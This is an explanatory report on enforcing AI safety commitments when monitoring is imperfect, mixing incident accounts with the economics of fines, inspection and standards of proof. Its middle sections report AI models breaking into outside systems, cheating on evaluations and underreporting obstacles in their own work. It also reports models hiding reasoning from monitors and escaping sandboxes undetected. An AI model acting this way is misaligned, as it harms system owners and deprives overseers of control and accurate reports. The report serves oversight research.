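# Enforcing AI safety commitments when monitoring is imperfect: thresholds and discretion

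## What AI safety commitments are and why breaches are hard to see

An AI safety commitment is an AI developer's or government's stated obligation to limit the risks of advanced AI systems. For example, developers have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back a release until protections are ready. Some of these promises are voluntary and others are legally binding. A breach is conduct that departs from what a commitment requires. Enforcers rarely see a breach directly, so they have to rely on signals. A signal is any observation that bears on whether a breach occurred, such as an audit finding, a test result, an employee's complaint, or a break-in at another company.

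One of the best-known commitments is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under it, a model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level when it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Promises like these are called if-then commitments. As a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, explains, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place or delay its work.

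Events in 2026 showed fairly well what keeping the promise looks like. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first model to get that rating, and described the stronger safeguards the rating required.

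The most obvious way to break the promise would be to keep training a Critical model without safeguards. A developer could also test the model half-heartedly and rate it High, delay the rating until after the training run, or accept inadequate safeguards. From outside, these less obvious breaches look much like compliance, and so does an honest mistake. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in that turned out to have been carried out by a different unreleased OpenAI model during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had no monitoring running on that model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A promise that takes effect at a stated capability level has little practical effect while the developer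 believes, rightly or wrongly, that its model is below that level.

### Who can enforce a commitment

Commitments differ most in who can act on a breach. Company safety frameworks are the weakest in this respect, since the company writes the framework, is bound by it and judges whether it has complied. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the twelve frameworks then in existence. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

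Updating matters because a company can avoid a future breach by changing the text of its commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with announcing the change in advance but argued that it had still broken promises people had relied on. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, argued that specific commitments had been the wrong strategy from the start. On a narrow reading there was no breach, because Anthropic changed the rule before acting against it. A company can also do more than its written policy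 requires. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A statute can make a company's own safety framework binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, and the state can enforce it. But the company still drafts the text, and a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so such a law can encourage vagueness unless it also sets some minimum content. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, partly does this by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

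Voluntary accords with governments involve an outside party, but one with no power to punish. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By METR's count, only twelve companies had published one by December 2025, so at least eight signatories had not. The shortfall was public, but no one had the authority to fine the companies for it. Governments can respond by embarrassing a company, withholding cooperation or legislating.

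Agreements between states have no court or regulator above the parties, so the parties have to enforce the terms on each other. For advanced AI, such agreements are still mostly proposals. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. Under the compact, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks.

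### How a breach comes to light

Most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from the developers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of its safety goals, an automated method for finding ways around its own safeguards, about three months early. Anthropic set the goal, chose how to measure it and judged the result. Its judgment may well be right, but readers have little way to check it. Self-reports are more likely to miss a breach than to report one that didn't happen. A developer has reasons to leave out bad news, and it cannot report what it did not monitor, as with the model that broke into Hugging Face. AI systems also now do part of the work that developers report on, which adds a newer source of error. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz highlights a finding from OpenAI's safety documentation that its GPT-6.2 models were more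 likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work.

Audits let outsiders check whether a developer is keeping its commitments, but only within the access that the developer grants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep further new models from it until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October a British minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Access to released models would not be enough, because companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house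 for months before release, and outsiders often cannot check whether a developer respects its own risk limits, as the business magazine Inc. Russia noted in its account of a letter from AISI to the prime minister. Auditors can also raise false alarms, for instance by mistaking missing paperwork for a missing safeguard.

Model evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Their results decide whether the "then" part of an if-then commitment applies. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes errors in both directions. A model may seem harmless because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or dangerous because it had memorised similar tasks from its training data. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five broke the rules of their tasks, some by looking up answers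 online. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Developers can allow for such errors with a buffer, adding safeguards when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. This catches more of the models that need safeguards, but also burdens some that don't.

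Whistleblowers can reveal information that the other channels miss, such as a test result that never reached the safety team. But an employee sees only part of a company and may mistake an ordinary disagreement for a breach or be motivated by a grievance. Employees probably fail to report real breaches more often than they make false reports, because speaking up can end a career.

Visible incidents are the hardest signals to deny, and the victim can report one without the developer's consent. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in first, and OpenAI confirmed its part later. Help Net Security listed two more cases in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its security tests, after a misconfiguration left a third party's test environment open to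 the internet. Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. Incidents come to light only after the damage, and they are poor evidence that a developer broke a commitment, because a developer can suffer a misconfiguration while keeping every promise, or skip a required safeguard for a year without an incident.

### How well monitors can watch AI systems

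Several of these channels depend on whether anyone can tell what an AI system did. Developers now commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes while it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) describes how well this still works and defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. The technical paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concluded that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

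The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech) reported the main measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing anything down, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

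In another experiment, the researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of its runs across the tests. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

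Testing may change what testers see. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2's reasoning included the possibility that it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told of a monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A clean monitoring log from a recent model therefore gives an enforcer weaker evidence of compliance than the same log from an older one.

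### False alarms and misses

Every channel described above can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a signal of a breach that did not happen. A miss is a breach that produces no signal, or one too weak to prompt action. An enforcer can reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence, but it will then miss more breaches. Demanding less evidence has the opposite effect.

In this invented example, an enforcer investigates 100 cases, 10 of which are real breaches, and scores the evidence in each from 0 to 10. In the table, the number before each arrow is the result if the enforcer acts on scores of 5 or more, and the number after it is the result if the enforcer raises the threshold to 8.

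| | Enforcer acts | Enforcer does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach (10 cases)** | Correct action: 8 → 5 | Miss: 2 → 5 |
| **No breach (90 cases)** | False alarm: 9 → 2 | Correct restraint: 81 → 88 |

The stricter standard of proof spares seven innocent developers but lets three more guilty ones go, and relaxing it again does the opposite. To reduce both errors at once, the enforcer needs better signals, such as fuller logs or wider access for auditors. Some breaches would also be missed under any standard of proof. If one of the ten took place on a system that no one was monitoring, its score is 0, and the enforcer could catch it only by acting against every developer.

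### Evidence, severity and reporting thresholds

The standard of proof in that example is an evidence threshold, which sets how strong the evidence of a breach must be before the enforcer acts. Two other thresholds are easy to confuse with it. The severity threshold sets how serious a breach must be before the enforcer punishes it. The reporting threshold sets how serious an event must be before a developer has to tell the authorities, and California's SB 53 sets one through its definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI's High and Critical levels instead measure what a model can do and determine when a duty begins.

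Suppose a developer has promised to monitor every training run of its strongest models, and a log suggests the monitor was off for a weekend. The evidence threshold determines whether the log is enough to conclude that the monitor was off, since the log could be faulty. If the monitor was off but no harm followed, the severity threshold determines whether the lapse deserves a fine. The reporting threshold determines whether the developer had to tell anyone about that weekend.

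An enforcer can set the thresholds for reporting, punishment and proof at different levels. It might require developers to report every lapse but punish only grave ones, and only on strong proof. An argument for forgiving small breaches therefore does not justify demanding more proof of large ones or letting developers leave small ones unreported. The thresholds do affect each other, because a high reporting threshold leaves the enforcer with fewer signals, which makes any given standard of proof harder to meet.

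The evidence threshold can also vary with the response. OpenAI has set a very low threshold for its own staff to pause an activity. When a monitor's alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Such a pause is a provisional measure, a temporary and reversible restriction while people establish the facts. A fine would need stronger evidence than an alert that staff could not disprove in 30 minutes.

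## How inspection and penalties combine to deter breaches

Whether a developer keeps a commitment depends partly on what it expects to lose by breaching it. Economists usually start from Gary Becker's theory of crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. Becker meant the theory to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences, so it extends easily to companies.

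Let p be the probability that a breach leads to a sanction, F the cost of that sanction to the developer, and G what the developer gains by breaching instead of complying. A developer that cares only about the average outcome expects a breach to bring in G and cost p × F. It therefore complies when

**p × F > G**

G covers only the extra profit from the breach, such as the money saved by skipping a safeguard or the sales from releasing a model three months early. This is usually far less than the model's total revenue. F includes legal costs and lost customers as well as the fine. p is lower than the chance of an inspection, because the breach must also produce a signal, the enforcer must pursue it, and the evidence must hold up. If 40% of breaches produce a usable signal, and the enforcer pursues half of those and wins 30% of the cases it pursues, p is 6%. Missed breaches and a stricter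 evidence threshold both lower p.

### The case for high fines and rare inspections

Only the product of p and F matters in this condition, so an enforcer can get the same deterrence from many combinations of the two. A $10 million fine with a 50% chance of a sanction, a $100 million fine with a 5% chance and a $500 million fine with a 1% chance all have an expected cost of $5 million. The enforcer spends different amounts on each, because inspectors, auditors and lawyers use up resources, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another.

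Becker made this precise by adding up three losses to society:

**L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × F × O**

O is the number of offences, D is the harm they do minus the offenders' gains, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the social cost of punishment, where b is about zero for fines and more than one for prison, since prison also costs the public money. Suppose the enforcer halves the probability of conviction, p, and doubles the penalty, F. The expected penalty stays the same, so a developer that cares only about the expected penalty behaves as before, and the first and last terms do not change. C falls because the enforcer catches fewer offenders. Repeating this step lowers C further, until p is close to zero and the fine is enormous.

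Relying on large fines instead of frequent inspection may appeal for AI, where breaches are hard to see and better monitoring is expensive. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed that punishments should be more severe when they are less certain. Becker showed that Bentham's rule holds if the enforcer can't control the probability of punishment. An enforcer that can choose both the probability and the fine should often raise both for more harmful offences. On that reasoning, a promise to secure a dangerous model should have more inspections and larger fines for breaches than a paperwork duty.

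Becker's argument for rare inspection also depends on how offenders feel about risk. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where p is the chance of conviction, F is the fine, Y is the income from the offence and U is the utility the offender gets from money. A rare, large fine deters a risk-averse offender more than a frequent, small one with the same average cost. The reverse is true for an offender who likes risk, so driving p towards zero is no longer the best policy. Becker cited early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the sentence. He took this as a sign that those offenders liked risk. These estimates are weak evidence about AI companies, though a developer that believes it must be first or fail could well behave in the same way.

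### Why fines should not simply be as large as possible

A company cannot pay more than it has. A $10 billion fine on a developer with $500 million in assets is in effect a $500 million fine, and at a 5% chance of a sanction it deters only breaches worth less than $25 million. Beyond that point the enforcer has to raise p. (Companies that a catastrophe would bankrupt anyway pose a harder version of this problem.)

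Polinsky and Shavell (1991) showed in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* that the best fine is generally smaller than the wealth of the richest offenders, and may be smaller than most people's wealth. Roughly, an enforcer that inspects often enough to deter people with little money can deter the rich at the same inspection rate without taking everything they own. Similarly, a regulator that oversees both a start-up and a technology giant cannot rely on a very high maximum fine to make up for rare inspections, because the start-up could not pay it.

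In *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2000) survey further complications, including mistakes by the enforcer, the cost of collecting fines, and risk aversion. Risk aversion makes extreme fines deter more, but it also counts against them, because living with a small chance of ruin harms risk-averse people. A more moderate fine avoids much of that harm.

Making a penalty very large can also make it less likely to be imposed. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. A regulator might likewise hesitate to impose a fine that would cripple a company if hospitals or the armed forces use its models.

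The economist George Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974; first published in 1970) that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal $5,000. If minor and serious offences carry the same penalty, nothing discourages an offender from moving from one to the other. Economists call this extra discouragement marginal deterrence. A developer that already faces the maximum fine for skipping one required test risks nothing more by skipping the rest. The enforcer therefore has to keep its largest penalties for the worst breaches, even if that means fining small ones less than it could. The expected penalty, p × F, has to rise with the gain from a breach, so the enforcer can also raise p by pursuing serious breaches more tenaciously.

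Stigler also objected to Becker subtracting the offender's gain from the harm. He doubted that society places any value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. The objection is weaker for AI commitments, because an early release that breaks a promise may still help the people who use the model. A regulator that ignored this benefit would overestimate the net harm.

### What current penalties can deter

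The size and form of a penalty matter, and both vary widely between laws. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's top ceiling, 7% or €35 million, applies to practices it bans outright, such as social scoring. California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, allows up to $2,500 per violation.

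Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion can gain $50 million by releasing a model before it finishes the safety tests it promised. The table shows how likely a sanction would have to be to deter the breach, assuming that the enforcer imposes the maximum sanction and that the developer loses nothing else.

| Penalty | Maximum total | Probability of a sanction needed |
|---|---|---|
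| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| SB 53, 100 violations | $100 million | More than 50% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $900 million | More than about 5.6% |
| Unfair Competition Law, one violation | $2,500 | Cannot deter |
| Unfair Competition Law, 1 million violations | $2.5 billion | More than 2% |

If a breach gains a developer $50 million, a single SB 53 penalty of $1 million leaves the developer $49 million ahead even if the state catches every breach, so better monitoring alone would not deter the breach. An EU fine of $900 million would deter it as long as the chance of detection was above about 5.6% ($50 million divided by $900 million).

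The California results depend almost entirely on how a court counts violations. If a sanction were certain, deterrence would require more than 50 violations under SB 53 or more than 20,000 under the Unfair Competition Law. With a 10% chance of a sanction, it would require ten times as many. A court might treat an unfinished set of tests as one violation, or count each missing test or each day the model was on sale. If the developer had also told customers that the tests were complete, a court could count each customer who was told this, and a chatbot with millions of users would then easily reach 20,000 violations. The developer has to guess which method a court would choose. If it sees a 10% chance that a court would count a million violations and otherwise expects one, the average penalty is about $250 million, and deterrence requires a 20% chance of a sanction.

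Percentage fines have weaknesses too. Enforcers rarely start at the maximum, and a fine of 0.5% of turnover in this example would be $150 million, which deters only if the chance of a sanction exceeds one in three. The maximum fine also depends on the company's size rather than on what it gains from the breach. A start-up with $200 million in turnover faces a ceiling of €15 million, far below the $50 million it might gain from the same early release. Because the ceiling is based on last year's turnover, it can also be well below what a fast-growing developer stands to gain.

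Even under the European rule, deterrence depends on whether repeated breaches are fined separately or together. Stigler noted that if each offence carries an independent chance p of being caught, the chance of catching the offender at least once in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5.6% per breach, a developer that commits twelve such breaches gains $600 million and has about an even chance of being caught. If the Commission imposed one maximum fine for the whole series, the expected fine would be only about $450 million, so a penalty just large enough to deter one breach would not deter all twelve.

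### Why companies often comply when fines are small

In practice, many companies comply even when Becker's condition suggests they would not. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, summarised evidence that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw, and that the expected penalties for those it did pursue were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied a good part of the time. Winston Harrington, an environmental economist, had offered an explanation in 1988. A regulator can use a firm's record to decide how closely to watch it, so a firm that gets caught faces more inspections and higher fines later.

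*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes a scheme in which the regulator sorts firms into two groups. In the relaxed group, it inspects 20% of firms each period and fines violators 50. In the strict group, it inspects 50% and fines violators 300. A violator caught in the relaxed group moves to the strict one. A firm found complying in the strict group has a 90% chance of moving back, while a firm that keeps violating stays there.

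Compliance costs 200 per period. In the strict group the expected fine is only 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate. But compliance can return the firm to the relaxed group, where the expected fine is 10. If the firm gives each period's costs 90% of the weight of the previous period's, violating forever in the strict group costs a discounted total of 1,500. Complying there, and violating whenever it returns to the relaxed group, costs about 877. The firm therefore complies in the strict group even though the expected fine is less than the cost of compliance, an effect economists call leverage.

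The strength of the effect follows from the general solution in Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. A firm in the strict group complies as long as its cost is no higher than

**p₂F₂ + β × p₂ × u × (p₂F₂ − p₁F₁) / (1 − β(1 − p₁))**

Here the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the relaxed and strict groups, u is the chance that a firm found complying moves back to the relaxed group, and β is the weight on next period's costs. The first term is the expected fine, and the second is the value of a chance to leave the strict group. With the numbers above, the limit is about 352, more than twice the expected fine. If u falls from 90% to 10%, the limit drops to about 172 and the same firm stops complying, so a regulator that never forgives a past breach loses most of this deterrent effect.

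Under this scheme, firms in the relaxed group still violate, because complying costs 200 and the expected fine is only 10. Over time, the firm in this example would spend about 69% of its periods in the relaxed group and comply only in the other 31%. Friesen proved that targeting gives no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. The regulator would then have to deter breaches in the relaxed group too, and the threat of transfer has no effect on a firm that always complies. Targeting may therefore suit record-keeping duties, where more compliance is better than less, but it is a poor way to enforce a promise when a single breach could cause a catastrophe.

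Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, so a regulator could probably afford to inspect all of them often. Targeting inspections would therefore save less money than it does for a regulator with thousands of factories and few inspectors. Limited access and poor signals are more likely to constrain an AI regulator than the cost of inspections.

Friesen found that a version of the scheme could save inspections by moving firms into the strict group at random and releasing them only after a clean inspection, but this works only if compliance costs and the compliance target are fairly low. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a proposal for a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms could never leave. It would deter strongly if inspections were always right, but with false alarms, every firm would eventually end up there. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties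 are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result may not hold when firms have different compliance costs that the regulator does not know. AI regulators usually face that situation, since only the developer knows what a delay would cost it.

### Evidence on targeting

Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme on 114 students, who chose whether to comply and earned money based on their results. When compliance cost 200, participants in the strict group violated 37% of the time if they had a 90% chance of returning to the relaxed group, and 49% of the time if they had a 10% chance. The theory predicted zero and 100%. The students responded to the incentives in the right direction but much less sharply than predicted, and the researchers found that ordinary decision errors explained this better than risk aversion did. When compliance cost 375, nobody should have complied in theory, but a higher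 chance of returning cut violations from 81% to 64%.

Real regulators use histories in this way. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that had committed only low-level violations until 2011, when a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The plant became a "high priority violator", a status that brings closer scrutiny and higher fines. The next year it had another small release, similar to the earlier ones, and its status doubled the fine. The plant left the list in 2013 after investing in pollution controls and better emissions monitoring.

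In the version published in 2020, Blundell and colleagues estimated what would happen if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. Pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage constant. These figures come from simulations with a model fitted to data on US plants, so they depend on how well the model captures plants' decisions. They are still strong evidence that basing penalties on a company's record can provide much of the deterrence that would otherwise require large fines. However, the working paper found that raising fines even faster for high priority violators would have had only a small effect.

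A sanction against one company can also deter others. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced the violation rate across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, counting the effect of the regulator's reputation on other plants. An additional inspection reduced violations much less, and sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Companies act on their own estimate of p, and a fine on a neighbour raises that estimate. The few leading AI developers watch each other closely, so the first sanctions against any of them may influence the others more than a long series of unpublicised inspections would.

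None of this proves that Harrington identified the main reason for high compliance. Heyes and Rickman proposed that the EPA overlooks violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others. If they are right, an outsider who saw only the overlooked violations would underestimate how much the agency achieved.

### When more monitoring fails to reduce harm

A developer can also respond to a sanction by changing how it breaches. Suppose a regulator penalises a developer for testing a model with weak prompts. The developer improves the prompts but gives the model too few tools, so the test still understates what the model can do. The regulator now has to discover the new problem from scratch.

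*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) analyses the contest between a regulator and a firm as a game. The regulator first commits to a detection technology. The firm then decides whether to do something harmful and, after each sanction, whether to pay for a redesign that the regulator must detect again. When sanctions are capped, the game has three equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. The firm may comply from the start, cause harm until the regulator recognises it and then stop, or keep redesigning indefinitely.

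A simplified example, which is not their model, shows how each outcome can arise. A developer gains $2 million a month from a breach. Each sanction costs it $1 million and each redesign costs it $3 million. A first breach is profitable if it earns more than $1 million before the regulator detects it, and a redesign is profitable if it earns more than $4 million.

| Time to recognise each version | What the developer does | Cases for the regulator | Duration of harm |
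|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Keeps redesigning | 2 a year | Continuous |
| 3 months | Keeps redesigning | 4 a year | Continuous |
| 6 weeks | Breaches once, then stops | 1 in total | 6 weeks |
| 2 weeks | Complies | None | None |

Cutting the recognition time from six months to three doubles the regulator's caseload without reducing the harm. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern for investment in AI monitoring. Below a certain level, more monitoring can create congestion, as the regulator keeps catching new versions of the same conduct. Above that level, the firm stops redesigning, although it may still cause harm until the regulator first recognises the breach. If the firm uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest more to reach that level. In the example, cutting the cost of a redesign to $1 million would make redesigning worthwhile again at a recognition time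 of six weeks.

The relevant speed is how quickly the regulator understands what it finds. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a related law article, distinguishes detecting suspicious conduct from recognising it as a new form of a known harm. A monitoring system might flag an odd test result within a day, but the regulator might still need months to work out that the developer had found a new way to understate its model's abilities.

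A busy regulator can therefore look more effective than it is. Stigler complained about this decades earlier. In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases to enforce the labelling of furs and textiles, but nobody could judge from these counts how much enforcement was worthwhile. An AI regulator that reported only the number of breaches it caught would have the same problem, since the count could double without any change in developers' behaviour.

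Jin and colleagues found that when too few people are available to check what an AI monitor flags, the monitor's false positive rate matters as much as how intensively it looks for breaches. Suppose a regulator scans 10,000 records, of which 50 show breaches, and its staff can review 100. A monitor that flags 80% of the breaches and 2% of the other records would produce about 239 alerts, and if the staff reviewed 100 of them at random, they would find about 17 breaches. A more sensitive monitor that flags 96% of the breaches but 5% of the other records would produce about 546 alerts, and the staff would find only about 9. If the regulator kept the first monitor's sensitivity but cut its false positive rate to 0.5%, there would be about 90 alerts, and the staff could check them all and find all 40 breaches among them.

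## How much evidence to require before acting

Once staff have checked an alert, the enforcer still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Let q be the probability that the developer committed a breach, given everything the enforcer knows. A is the cost of a false alarm, such as a needless delay to a useful product, and M is the cost of a miss, such as an attack that a safeguard would have stopped. An enforcer that acts expects to lose (1 − q) × A, because it may be wrong. An enforcer that does nothing expects to lose q × M. Acting is the better choice when

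**q > A / (A + M)**

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the evidence threshold is 50%. This matches the usual standard in American civil cases, where the claimant must show that something is more likely true than not. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/11, or about 9%. A threshold of 95%, which is one way to read "beyond a reasonable doubt", makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as harmful as a miss.

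How much evidence to require depends only on the ratio between the harm from a wrongful sanction and the harm from a missed breach. The legal economist Louis Kaplow observed in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that multiplying both by the same factor leaves the required evidence unchanged. The risk that a sanction could ruin a developer is therefore not enough to justify requiring near-certainty, since a missed breach may do just as much harm.

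### From a signal to a probability

To find q, the enforcer needs three numbers: the share of developers that commit a breach in the first place (the prior), the share of breaches that produce the signal (the hit rate), and the share of compliant developers that produce it anyway (the false alarm rate). Suppose these are 5%, 80% and 10%. Among 1,000 audited developers, 50 would be in breach and 950 would be compliant. The audits would flag 40 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, so only 40 of the 135 flagged developers would really be in breach:

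**q = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%**

The probability that a flagged developer is in breach is too low to act on if wrongly penalizing a compliant developer and missing a breach are equally harmful, but more than high enough if missing a breach is ten times as harmful. It is lower than many people expect from an audit that is right in most cases, because compliant developers outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces more flags than the real breaches do. The result depends heavily on the assumed breach rate.

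| Prior | Probability of a breach after a flag | Equal costs (threshold 50%) | Miss costs ten times as much (threshold 9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | Do not act | Do not act |
| 5% | 30% | Do not act | Act |
| 20% | 67% | Act | Act |

For AI commitments, the prior is probably the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because there are few leading developers, most of their commitments are recent, and nobody has a reliable count of past breaches. Two regulators could reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same audit. A second signal often helps more than arguing about the prior. If an independent test with the same error rates also points to a breach, q, the probability of a breach, rises from 30% to about 77%. A second audit that relies on the same faulty log would add almost no information.

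OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports similar figures for a monitor that screens how customers use this coding model. On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitor caught 77.8% of the risky cybersecurity prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were actually risky. The second figure could be higher or lower in ordinary traffic, where risky prompts are rarer but also easier to recognise. OpenAI chose to accept many false alarms to catch more misuse. One mild response to a flag is to send some of the traffic to a less capable model. Before OpenAI suspends or bans an account, it also looks at the account's behaviour over time, and staff review some of the high-risk cases.

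Because A depends on the response, so does the evidence threshold. With a 5% prior, an enforcer that considers a miss more than 19 times as costly as a false alarm should act against every developer before any signal arrives. That is sensible if acting means requiring everyone to keep logs, and absurd if it means fining everyone. (Very large or permanent losses can push the ratio far beyond 19.)

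Kaplow compares deciding whether to act on uncertain evidence to a doctor's choice of whether to operate on a patient who may or may not be ill. The comparison works for decisions about the future, such as whether a developer may release a model, because the decision itself can prevent the harm. A fine for a past breach comes too late to prevent the harm. It can only influence developers that have not yet decided what to do, so the enforcer must consider how its standard of proof changes the risks they face.

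### Why wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence

Becker's condition, p × F > G, assumes that a developer that complies is safe from sanctions. In 1986 the economist Ivan Png dropped that assumption. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, illustrate his argument with a $50 fine. If offenders have a 50% chance of conviction, an offence costs them $25 on average, and anyone who would gain less than that stays honest. But if innocent people also have a 10% chance of conviction, they pay $5 on average without offending. Offending then adds only $20 to the expected fine, so someone who would gain $22 is no longer deterred.

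If w is the chance that a compliant developer receives a sanction anyway, the condition for deterrence becomes

**(p − w) × F > G**

Deterrence depends on the gap between an offender's risk of being punished and an innocent party's risk. In Png's model, raising the innocent party's risk by one percentage point weakens deterrence exactly as much as lowering the offender's risk by one point.

An enforcer should not always demand stronger proof, because doing so can weaken deterrence. In the invented example of 100 cases from the first section, an enforcer that acted on scores of 5 or more sanctioned 80% of the developers in breach and 10% of the others, a gap of 70 points. Raising the threshold to 8 cut these shares to 50% and about 2%, a gap of 48 points. With a fine of $100 million, the lower threshold deters breaches worth up to $70 million and the higher one only those worth up to $48 million,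 even though the lower threshold punishes more innocent developers. Lowering the threshold too far also weakens deterrence. If the enforcer sanctioned 90% of developers in breach and 40% of compliant ones, the gap would shrink to 50 points. The gap is widest when the threshold is set at the score that a breach and compliance are equally likely to produce, whatever the prior probability of a breach.

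These figures assume that the enforcer investigates everyone. If it investigated half of the developers in breach but only a tenth of the compliant ones, the lower threshold would give p = 40% and w = 1%, and wrongful sanctions would hardly affect deterrence. Better targeting of investigations can therefore partly substitute for a stricter standard of proof.

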